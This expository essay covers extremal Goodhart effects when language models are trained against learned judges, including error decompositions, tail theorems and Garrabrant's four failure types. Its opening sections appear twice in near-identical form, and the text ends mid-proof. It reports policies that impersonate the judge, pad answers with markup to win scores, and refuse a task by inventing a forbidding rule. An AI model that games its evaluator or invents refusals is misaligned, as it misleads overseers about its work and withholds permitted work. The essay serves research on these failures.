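# Extremal Goodhart and tail behavior when optimizing against learned judges

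## The argument and the terms it uses

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Extremal Goodhart is the version that concerns extreme values. A measure can track the thing it stands for across the ordinary range but stop tracking it at very high values, because those values tend to arise in unusual conditions. In AI, the measure is often a learned judge, a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers train language models to raise these scores when no program can check the answers directly, and many researchers have studied what happens to the real quality of the outputs as the scores rise.

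Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high reward become more likely. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge read the problem and the finished solution, without an answer key, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the answer key only for their own measurements. On problems outside the training set, the reward kept rising, while accuracy climbed to about 73 percent and then declined. Many solutions now contained passages impersonating the judge or another participant, and by 30 percent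 of the way through training, about 90 percent of outputs did.

### Score, quality and error

The model in training is the policy, and the model that scores it is the judge. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on comparisons between outputs until they return a number for any single one. Others are general language models with a prompt asking whether an answer is correct. Either way, an output has a true quality V, which is what the developers want, and a score U, which is what the judge reports. The error X is the difference between them, so that

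$$U = V + X.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sets up the problem in this notation. Because X is defined as the judge's score minus V, the equation holds for any judge. Only claims about how X behaves, such as that it is independent of V, are assumptions.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a large X from its training runs. The question asks how many pictures three children drew in total, if they drew 5, 8 and 28. A small policy set out every step properly but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. Nothing else in the text was strange. A judge with seven billion parameters scored the answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer's true quality is 0, so X is 0.82.

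When answers are either right or wrong, V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge only accepts or rejects, X is 1 for a wrong answer that it accepts, −1 for a right answer that it rejects, and 0 otherwise. The average of X is then the acceptance rate minus the accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracked this average while a Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics, in an answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. Acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, so the average of X grew from about 0.51 to about 0.74. It grew because the judge accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, which is its false-positive rate.

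Essays and stories have no answer key, so researchers usually use a stronger model's score in place of V and call that model the gold judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that graded outputs from 0 to 9. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually received a 9 from the judge that trained them, while their grades from the gold judge fell. The gold judge also makes errors. One policy, trained on a judge that did reason, got high gold grades by refusing the task, inventing a rule that forbade it and then praising the refusal. A curve labelled "true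 quality" in this kind of work shows another model's score, and I would keep that in mind only where the score and true quality could plausibly differ.

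## The argument and the terms it uses

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the version called extremal Goodhart, a measure can track what it stands for across the ordinary range but stop tracking it at very high values, because those values tend to arise in unusual conditions. In AI, the measure is often a learned judge, a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers train language models to raise these scores when no program can check the answers directly, and many papers study how the real quality of the outputs changes as the scores rise.

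*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI's judgments supply the reward and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge read the problem and the finished solution, without an answer key, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. On problems outside the training set, the reward kept rising, while accuracy measured against the answer key rose to about 73 percent and then fell. The trained model had begun inserting passages that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 30 percent of the way through training,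 about 90 percent of its outputs contained them.

### Score, quality and error

The model in training is the policy, and the model that scores it is the judge. Some judges are reward models, which developers train on comparisons between outputs until they return a number for any single one. Others are general language models with a prompt asking whether an answer is correct. Either way, an output has a true quality V, which is what the developers want, and a score U, which is what the judge reports. The error X is the difference between them, so that

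$$U = V + X.$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) sets up the problem in this notation. Because X is defined as the judge's score minus V, the equation holds for any judge. The only assumptions are about how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a large X from its training runs. The question asks how many pictures three children drew in total, if they drew 5, 8 and 28. A small policy wrote an otherwise ordinary answer that set out every step properly but added the three numbers to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters scored this answer 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its true quality is 0, so X is 0.82.

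When answers are either right or wrong, V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the judge only accepts or rejects, X is 1 for a wrong answer that it accepts, −1 for a right answer that it rejects, and 0 otherwise. The average of X is then the acceptance rate minus the accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracked this average while a Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics, in an answer format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. Acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, so the average of X rose from about 0.51 to about 0.74. The increase came from a rise in the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

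Essays and stories have no answer key, so researchers usually use the scores of a stronger model, the "gold" judge, in place of V. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its preferences. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did much the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that graded outputs from 0 to 9. When their smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually received a 9 from the judge they were trained against, while their grades from the gold judge fell. A curve labelled "true quality" in this kind of experiment shows the gold judge's scores, which can also be wrong. For example, one policy trained against a judge that did reason received high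 gold grades by refusing the task, inventing a rule that forbade it and then praising the refusal.

Some work divides X into bias and noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the gold reward plus a bias term plus noise. The bias term covers tendencies such as scoring long or confident answers too highly. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the noise but not the bias.

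### Three models of optimization

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure selects for high scores. Theorists mostly study it through three idealized procedures, each of which favours the high-scoring outputs of a starting policy $\pi_0$.

The simplest way to model optimization pressure is with a threshold t, where a higher t means more pressure. The threshold keeps only those outputs from the starting policy whose score U is at least t, and the average quality V of these outputs is $E[V \mid U \ge t]$.

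Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it in practice, and it also appears in theoretical work. A larger N applies more optimization pressure.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a lower β shifts more probability toward high-scoring outputs. Actual training may not reach this solution, and it often omits the penalty.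 Wang left it out, as did Liu and colleagues in their main runs.

KL divergence also serves as a gauge of pressure for the other two procedures. A threshold that keeps the top fraction p of outputs has a divergence of log(1/p). For best-of-N the usual figure is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The derivation uses each output's score quantile u, which is its rank among the starting policy's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single random output, u is uniform. The best of N falls below a given u with probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. Since the uniform density is 1, this is also the ratio of new probability to old. The average logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N−1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N for the best of N.

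For N = 64, log N is 4.16 and (N−1)/N is 0.98, so the difference is about 3.2 nats. This means that an output chosen by best-of-64 is typically about 24 times as likely as it was before selection. The difference grows slowly with N. It is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and about 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues drew in their largest test.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N grows, because selection can at most make the better output certain. The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are rare. If no output has a probability above δ, it overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is less than 0.01 nats for N = 64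 and δ of one in a million. Long answers, unlike one-word answers, usually meet that condition. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way and extends the method to other measures of divergence.

Researchers still state optimization pressure as a KL budget, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), but KL is a reliable measure of pressure only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve quality and to damage it. A policy can greatly increase its KL through changes that don't affect the score.

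Quantiles give a compact way to ask whether more search helps. Let Q(u), the quality curve, be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u. The average quality under best-of-N is then

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\, Q(u)\, du.$$

At N = 64, half of the selected outputs come from the top 1.1 percent by score, and as N grows the result depends increasingly on the curve near u = 1. If the curve bends down far enough there, average quality peaks at some turning point N* and falls with further search. This fall in true quality while the score keeps rising is called overoptimization.

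### Light and heavy tails

The tail of X, described by the function $\bar F(x) = P(X > x)$, determines how often very large errors occur. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\bar F(x)$ goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Every other tail is light. The exponential distribution is light, since with rate 1 and t = ½ the product goes to zero.

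| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding 3 | Exceeding 5 | Exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | light | 1 in 741 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 10²³ |
| Exponential, rate 1 | light | 1 in 20 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | heavy | 1 in 35 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 940 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 3 | heavy | 1 in 27 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 |

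These distributions differ in spread, so the useful comparison is within each row. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 units makes errors above it about 150 times rarer for the exponential distribution but only 8 times rarer for the Pareto. Errors above 3 units are more common under the exponential than under either heavy-tailed distribution, so a modest sample of ordinary outputs may reveal little about the tail. Theorems by Kwa and colleagues show that, when error is independent of quality, the outcome of strong optimization depends on whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

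Strictly speaking, no real judge has a heavy tail, because a model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a maximum score. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it gets large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. Even this looser definition hardly applies to a judge that returns a number between 0 and 1, because X can never be huge. The danger with such a judge is that false positives become common.

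### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument about learned judges runs as follows.

1. Strong optimization selects outputs with extreme scores.
2. Outputs with extreme scores lie far from the data on which the judge learned to score.
3. The judge's errors are large there.
4. Error therefore makes up most of an extreme score.
5. True quality therefore stalls or falls as optimization continues.
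6. Past some capability gap between policy and judge, exploitation of the judge's errors is therefore unavoidable.

Steps 2 and 3 describe extremal Goodhart, one of four failures in a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with length. If the longer answer is always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length without limit. A policy optimized hard against it will then produce answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. The steps apply less clearly to a prompted judge, because nobody trained it on scored examples of the task and it is unclear what "far from the data" would mean.

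Step 6 is a stronger claim than most experimenters make. Kenton and colleagues describe a trend when they write that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". According to the argument, that trend also has a point past which no choice of training method would help. The argument also assumes that the gap is what matters. Wang calls this the gap account and contrasts it with a judge account, in which how fast and how far a policy exploits the judge depends on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy's skill.

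The gap between policy and judge has no standard measure. Kenton and colleagues had the judge model solve the problems itself. It got 67 percent right on the validation set, and the policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Wang takes the difference in log-odds between the policy's accuracy and the judge's AUC, which is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Gap sizes from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

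Neither step 4 nor step 5 implies the other, though discussions often treat a score made mostly of error as evidence that quality has stopped improving. Gao and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and Gaussian, quality rises on average by a fixed share of any gain in score. If the variance of X is four times that of V, that share is one fifth. An output that scores 10 points above average is then on average 2 points better than average, with 8 points of error. At 20 points above average, the figures are 4 and 16. True quality keeps rising on average with the score, even though error makes up four fifths of the gain at every level.

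Quality can also stall without any judge error. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with the answer key as the reward, so X was essentially zero apart from mistakes in extracting the final answer. After 150 training steps, the smaller policy's accuracy had risen by 0.022 (95 percent interval −0.015 to 0.059), which is not a detectable improvement. Getting from step 4 to step 5 of the argument requires showing that the quality curve flattens or turns down near u = 1, and the size of the error is not enough to show this.

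## Four ways a measure fails under optimization

A quality curve can flatten or turn down near the top for several reasons. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then divided most of these further. Researchers still start from the same four. For example, the 2026 paper *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* cites them and then treats reward hacking as a property of the component that evaluates the work, not of the agents that do it.

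### Regressional failure

In the regressional case, the judge's error X is normally distributed noise unrelated to V. An output with an unusually high score tends to have both high quality and a positive error, so its quality is predictably lower than its score. If a judge casts eight independent votes on each solution, and each vote on a certain kind of wrong solution has a 60 percent chance of being favourable, about 1 in 60 of those wrong solutions will get eight favourable votes. A developer who keeps only solutions with perfect scores will keep these wrong ones too.

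Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic failure, since every inexact measure has it. It is also the mildest, because quality keeps rising with the score when quality and noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same is true when quality is normally distributed and noise stays within a narrow range. In their experiments, however, the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise had some other shape or another mechanism was involved, and they expected extremal failure to be the main cause.

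The shape of the noise matters. *Robust Delegation*, an essay by Abram Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which quality V is standard normal and the error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. An output that scores 11 then almost certainly has quality 1, while an output that scores −7 almost certainly has quality 3. A developer who knows how the errors are distributed should pick the output with the lower score. In principle, this kind of correction deals with regressional failure, but it needs a trustworthy model of the judge's errors.

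### Extremal failure

Demski and Garrabrant liken regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two types.

In model insufficiency, the relationship between features and quality is the same everywhere, but the judge has learned too simple a version of it. Suppose that an answer L hundred words long has quality V = L − L²/20. If the answers in the judge's training data have at most 200 words, L²/20 never exceeds 0.2, and a judge that learns the score U = L will look nearly perfect. Quality peaks at 1,000 words, where V is 5 and U is 10. At 2,000 words, V is 0 and U is 20.

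In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

$$V = \begin{cases} U + x & \text{if } U \le a \\ U + y & \text{if } U > a. \end{cases}$$

One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. A judge of mathematics could fail similarly. It may grade ordinary solutions well, but if a solution contains a passage impersonating the judge, the verdict may depend more on that passage than on the mathematics. Most solutions contained such a passage late in the training run by Kenton and colleagues.

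Under model insufficiency, ordinary data already show the curvature, if only faintly, so a more flexible judge with enough precise labels could learn it. If a new regime begins beyond the range of ordinary data, developers would have to collect judgments on outputs from that regime, because ordinary data contain no trace of it.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* sorts some familiar failures of AI agents into these categories. An agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of following the course, which counts as a change of regime. An agent that breaks a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases is a case of model insufficiency.

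### A strong correlation with a bad end point

In Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal failure, U and V are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but only points inside the ball U² + V² < n are kept. An optimizer then draws more and more of these points and selects the one with the highest U. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and n = 25, so the ball has a radius of 5.

Without the cut, points with score U have an average quality of 0.8U, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The line 0.8U leaves the ball where U² + 0.64U² = 25, at U = 5/√1.64 ≈ 3.9. In a normal distribution, about 1 point in 21,000 lies above 3.9, so the boundary matters little until the search reaches roughly 20,000 samples. Average quality starts to fall at about U = 3.7, slightly before the line reaches the edge, because the cut removes the best points at each score first. From then on, the limit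 on quality, √(25 − U²), pulls the average down, and both reach zero at U = 5.

| Score U | Share of points scoring higher, with the cut | Average V without the cut | Average V with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 in 800 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 1 in 19,000 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4.0 | 1 in 180,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 130 million | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 1 in 45 trillion | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | none | 4.0 | 0 |

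Garrabrant gives the end point as U = n and V = 0. But n bounds the sum of the squares, so the highest possible score is √n, not n.

The cut removes only about 1 point in 5,000, so the correlation across the remaining points is still almost exactly 0.8. A developer who checked the judge on a few thousand ordinary outputs would see nothing wrong. But sampling alone reaches the bad region very slowly. Best-of-N would need more than 100 million samples to bring average quality down to 2. Training could reach it sooner, because training changes which outputs are common.

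Without the cut, quality never turns down. For any jointly normal pair, the average of V at a given U is a straight line, so if a higher score means better quality among ordinary outputs, it means the same among extreme ones. This is true even if the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that average quality above a high threshold t grows like

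$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, t,$$

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X and c is their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which makes the slope positive. In Garrabrant's example a is 1, b is 0.4 and c is −0.2, so the slope is 0.8, as it should be. The uncut pair therefore shows regressional failure only. Its scores overstate quality by a growing amount, but more search always helps. Extremal failure enters with the boundary.

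*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how boundaries also cause reversals in reinforcement learning. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and the true reward and the proxy reward each increase steadily in a fixed direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, training on the proxy from a point inside the solid first raises the true reward too. When the policy reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, which may lower the true reward. Across a large set of small simulated environments, the true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of experiments. The proxies were fixed functions rather than learned judges, so limits on what a policy can do are enough to cause a reversal.

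### Causal failure

Causal failure happens when an intervention raises the score by changing something other than quality. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Padding an answer then raises U without changing V. Fluency could cause the same failure in judges that evaluate agents. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how a judge without ground-truth labels can drift toward rewarding fluency over the outcome.

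Manheim and Garrabrant list three places to intervene: a cause that quality and score share, a link in the chain between them, or the score itself. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause. Students may do better on two related tests, but their score on each test now predicts their score on the other less well. A teacher who changes the grades acts on the score itself.

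Garrabrant also offers a test for causal failure, which goes away under pure selection. Longer answers from the starting policy are more informative on average, so choosing the longest of N still does better than choosing at random. Once a policy learns to pad its answers, length no longer indicates how informative they are.

### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, another agent uses the developer's measure to pursue its own goal W. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases in which the agent already had this goal from cases in which the developer's incentive changed it. They call the second kind cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

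Their model shows how an agent with a prior goal can take over someone else's selection. The developer selects for U = V + X, and the agent, knowing this, selects beforehand for W times X. For example, a policy might favour some brand, with W measuring how much an answer promotes it. The policy could write its promotional answers in a polished style that the judge overrates, and its critical answers in a plain style that the judge underrates. Promotional answers need not become more common overall, but they will make up most of the high-scoring answers that the developer keeps.

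A cobra effect is closer to what happens in ordinary training. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric, and reinforcement learning on a judge's score likewise pushes the policy toward higher scores. This doesn't imply that the policy has goals or deliberately models the judge. Training makes any text that wins votes more likely, which could be enough to produce the impersonation that Kenton and colleagues observed, even though it looks adversarial. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that the trends they measured might break down for models capable of them.

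### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, and this remains true at every height, then height is an imperfect measure of basketball ability, but selecting on it doesn't make it a worse one. The post suggests keeping the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

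This is a fair point about normally distributed error, but not about all independent error. If the error has a heavy enough tail, the highest scores stop being informative about quality, even though the error is unrelated to quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats this as a regressional failure, so excluding regressional failure from Goodhart's law would exclude this collapse too.

The same post argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad. The other categories concern statistics or causes, but this one concerns agents, and it covers quite different problems. For example, executives who inflate reported earnings to get a bonus are corrupting information. The post contrasts them with an agent that was learning to navigate a room where penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to do that.

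David Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He later argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. *Classifying specification problems* similarly notes that an adversary can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. On this view, "adversarial" describes who is looking for the judge's errors but not what kind they find.

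Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, would replace the four categories with three, based on what the optimizer got wrong: which variables affect which, the form of those effects, or the distribution of the random parts. These correspond loosely to causal, extremal and regressional failure, and adversarial failure has no separate category.

### Classification by outcome

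Garrabrant's mechanisms explain how score and quality diverge, but not how bad the result is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies failures by their result. It tracks the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring fraction of outputs as that fraction shrinks. The effect is called weak if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further optimization harmful. In an extreme version, called infinite, average quality falls without limit.

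In two of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weak effect occurs with exponential error, where average quality rises to a plateau and stays there. The strong effect occurs with power-law error, which has a heavy tail. Average quality then rises at first but falls back toward 0.5, its value before any selection.

Correlation can be a misleading test, however. For a jointly normal pair it also goes to zero, although quality keeps rising forever. The scores in a thin top slice are nearly equal, so they can account for little of the variation in quality within it. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore look at average quality as well, and they distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

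- None: the correlation stays positive, and average quality approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but average quality still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: average quality stays below some level that is short of its maximum.
- Strong: average quality goes to its minimum.

"Strong" has a stricter meaning here than in the 2024 paper. In Garrabrant's ball, the correlation among the top points becomes negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call strong. But average quality ends at 0, far above the ball's lowest values of about −5, so the effect is only weak under the later definitions, though a weak effect can still erase everything that optimization gained. For a judge of right and wrong answers, a strong effect in the later sense would mean that accuracy falls to zero.

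The same mechanism can lead to different outcomes, as the following grid shows. The extremal and causal rows use made-up examples of a judge that rewards length.

| Mechanism | Quality approaches its maximum (none or benign) | Quality stays short of its maximum (weak) | Quality goes to its minimum (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Quality and independent error are both normal | Independent error has a much heavier tail than quality | Impossible |
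| Extremal | Beyond the training data, extra words add half as much quality as before | Beyond the training data, extra words add nothing | Beyond the training data, extra words do more and more harm |
| Causal | The policy becomes more informative, which raises both length and quality | The policy pads its answers and leaves the content alone | Padding gradually replaces the content |

The first two regressional entries follow from theorems by Kwa and colleagues. The third is impossible because, when error is independent of quality, a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection can't push average quality below its starting level. Adversarial failure has no row because an adversary works through the other mechanisms.

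### Several mechanisms in one training run

A policy trained against a judge can trigger all four mechanisms at once. In the run by Kenton and colleagues, eight votes left some noise in the reward, so part of a high score could be luck. The impersonating passages were unlike anything in ordinary solutions, which makes the failure extremal. They could also win votes without improving the mathematics, which makes it causal. It would also be adversarial if the policy was pursuing a goal through the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same mixture in general terms, with superficial correlates of quality coming to dominate the score outside the familiar distribution.

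Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional failure first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This is plausible as a rough tendency, and extremal failure does appear late in the ball example. But how much optimization it takes to reach extremal failure depends on the judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a run on grade-school mathematics with a judge of only 1.5 billion parameters. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy began to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags.

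Garrabrant's test for causal failure suggests a way to distinguish some of these mechanisms. Best-of-N only selects among outputs that the starting policy already produces, so it cannot teach the policy to pad. If a trained policy has lower true quality than best-of-N at the same average score, training has probably raised the score in a way that selection did not. The comparison can't show whether the failure is causal or extremal, because training may also have reached kinds of output that the starting policy almost never produces.

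## When judge error is independent of quality

Regressional failure is the easiest of the four to analyse exactly, because the judge's error X is independent of the quality V, so knowing how good an answer is doesn't help predict how far off its score will be. Real judges rarely behave like this, but the assumption isolates the effect of selection when the judge has no particular tendency to overrate bad answers. The outcome depends mainly on the tail of X and ranges from unlimited improvement in quality to none.

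### Normal error

Suppose V and X are both normal with mean 0, and that V has a standard deviation of 1 and X a standard deviation of 3. An output with quality v and error x then has a probability density proportional to exp(−v²/2 − x²/18). Of all the ways to reach a score u, the most likely is the one that minimizes

$$\frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{(u-v)^2}{18},$$

which is v = u/10. For normal variables the most likely value is also the average. On average, error therefore makes up 90 percent of every high score, yet quality never stops rising, just as in the earlier example where error's share was four fifths.

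Average quality rises slowly, though. Best-of-1,000 with this judge gives an average score of about 10.2 and an average quality of about 1.0. With a perfect judge, best-of-4 would give the same quality. Even with a million samples, this judge only brings average quality to about 1.5.

The correlation between score and quality also fades among the highest-scoring outputs. It is 0.32 overall, about 0.09 among the top 1 in 1,000 and about 0.06 among the top 1 in a million. It approaches zero, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it does so only at the rate of one over the square root of a logarithm. Average quality still rises, from about 1.1 in the top thousandth to about 1.6 in the top millionth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. A developer who saw how poorly the score ranked the highest-scoring outputs might wrongly conclude that more search was pointless.

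### How a threshold weighs quality

To see what happens with other kinds of error, suppose a developer keeps every output that scores at least t. An output of quality v passes if its error is at least t − v, which has probability $\bar F(t-v)$, where $\bar F$ is the tail of X. If f is the density of V, the average quality of the outputs that pass is

$$E[V \mid U \ge t] = \frac{\int v\, f(v)\, \bar F(t-v)\, dv}{\int f(v)\, \bar F(t-v)\, dv}.$$

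So selection reweights each level of quality by its chance of passing. A better output needs less error to pass, and the table shows how much this helps when t is large. It gives the ratio of an output's chance of passing to that of an output one unit lower in quality, which needs an error of t.

| Error needed by the worse output | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, rate 1 | Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 3 |
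|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.17 |

With normal error, the advantage of being better grows without limit. With exponential error it stays the same, and with Pareto error it disappears.

### Error with a tail lighter than every exponential

Kwa and colleagues turn the normal column into a general result, their Theorem 6. It assumes that X is independent of V, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

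$$\frac{\bar F(t+1)}{\bar F(t)} \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

This condition means that each additional unit of error eventually becomes rarer by an ever larger factor. It is slightly stronger than requiring a tail lighter than every exponential, because it also excludes tails that drop in large jumps. Under these assumptions, average quality above the threshold grows without limit as t rises.

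The proof compares outputs of quality below c with those above c + 1, where c can be any number. The better outputs need at least one unit less error to pass, so as t rises they outnumber the worse ones by a growing factor, and the worse ones become a negligible share of those that pass. The worse outputs also can't pull the average down by getting worse as t rises, because the better outputs among them are still more likely to pass. The average quality of passing outputs therefore ends up at c or higher. Since this holds for every c, the average grows without limit.

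This result doesn't depend on the size of the error or the shape of V's tail. Selecting with a judge whose error is normal and a hundred times as spread out as quality would still raise quality without limit, but it would take an impractical amount of search.

### One big jump

Heavy-tailed error leads to the opposite result because large sums arise differently when tails are heavy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this with densities that fall like exp(−|x|^c), where a smaller c means a heavier tail. Suppose quality V and error X both have such a density and their sum has to reach 10. Combinations with a smaller |V|^c + |X|^c are more likely. With c = 2, a normal shape, this total is 25 + 25 = 50 for an even split and 100 when one variable supplies all 10, so the typical high score has some quality and some error. With c = ½, the total is about 4.5 for an even split and only about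 3.2 when one variable supplies all 10, so the typical high score is nearly all quality or nearly all error. The switch occurs at c = 1, the exponential shape, where both totals are 10.

If quality V and error X have the same heavy tail, each is equally likely to be the source of an extreme score. If error reaches large values more easily, it accounts for nearly all extreme scores. The post considers a case in which the same amount of selection raises quality only half as far as error. For example, the 99th percentile of V is half that of X. In the limit, all of the optimization then goes into error.

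Theorem 5 in the paper by Kwa and colleagues makes this precise. It again assumes that V is independent of X and has a finite mean, and it adds two conditions:

- X is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent copies of X exceeds a large x about twice as often as a single copy does.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p times the ratio of V's tail to X's tail goes to zero.

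Then the average quality of outputs above the threshold goes back to E[V], its value before any selection.

The definition has a factor of two because a large sum typically comes from one big jump, meaning a single large error, and either of the two errors can be the large one. For standard normal errors, a sum of two exceeds 10 about 100 billion times as often as a single error does, because two moderate errors are much more likely than one enormous one. Subexponential distributions include the Pareto, the log-normal and those with tails like exp(−x^a) for a between 0 and 1. All subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed, but a few irregular heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential.

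The proof sorts the outputs that pass by their quality, using a cut-off h that grows much more slowly than the threshold t:

- **Quality between −h and h.** These outputs needed an error between t − h and t + h. A heavy tail is almost flat over such a short range, so good and bad outputs pass at nearly the same rate.
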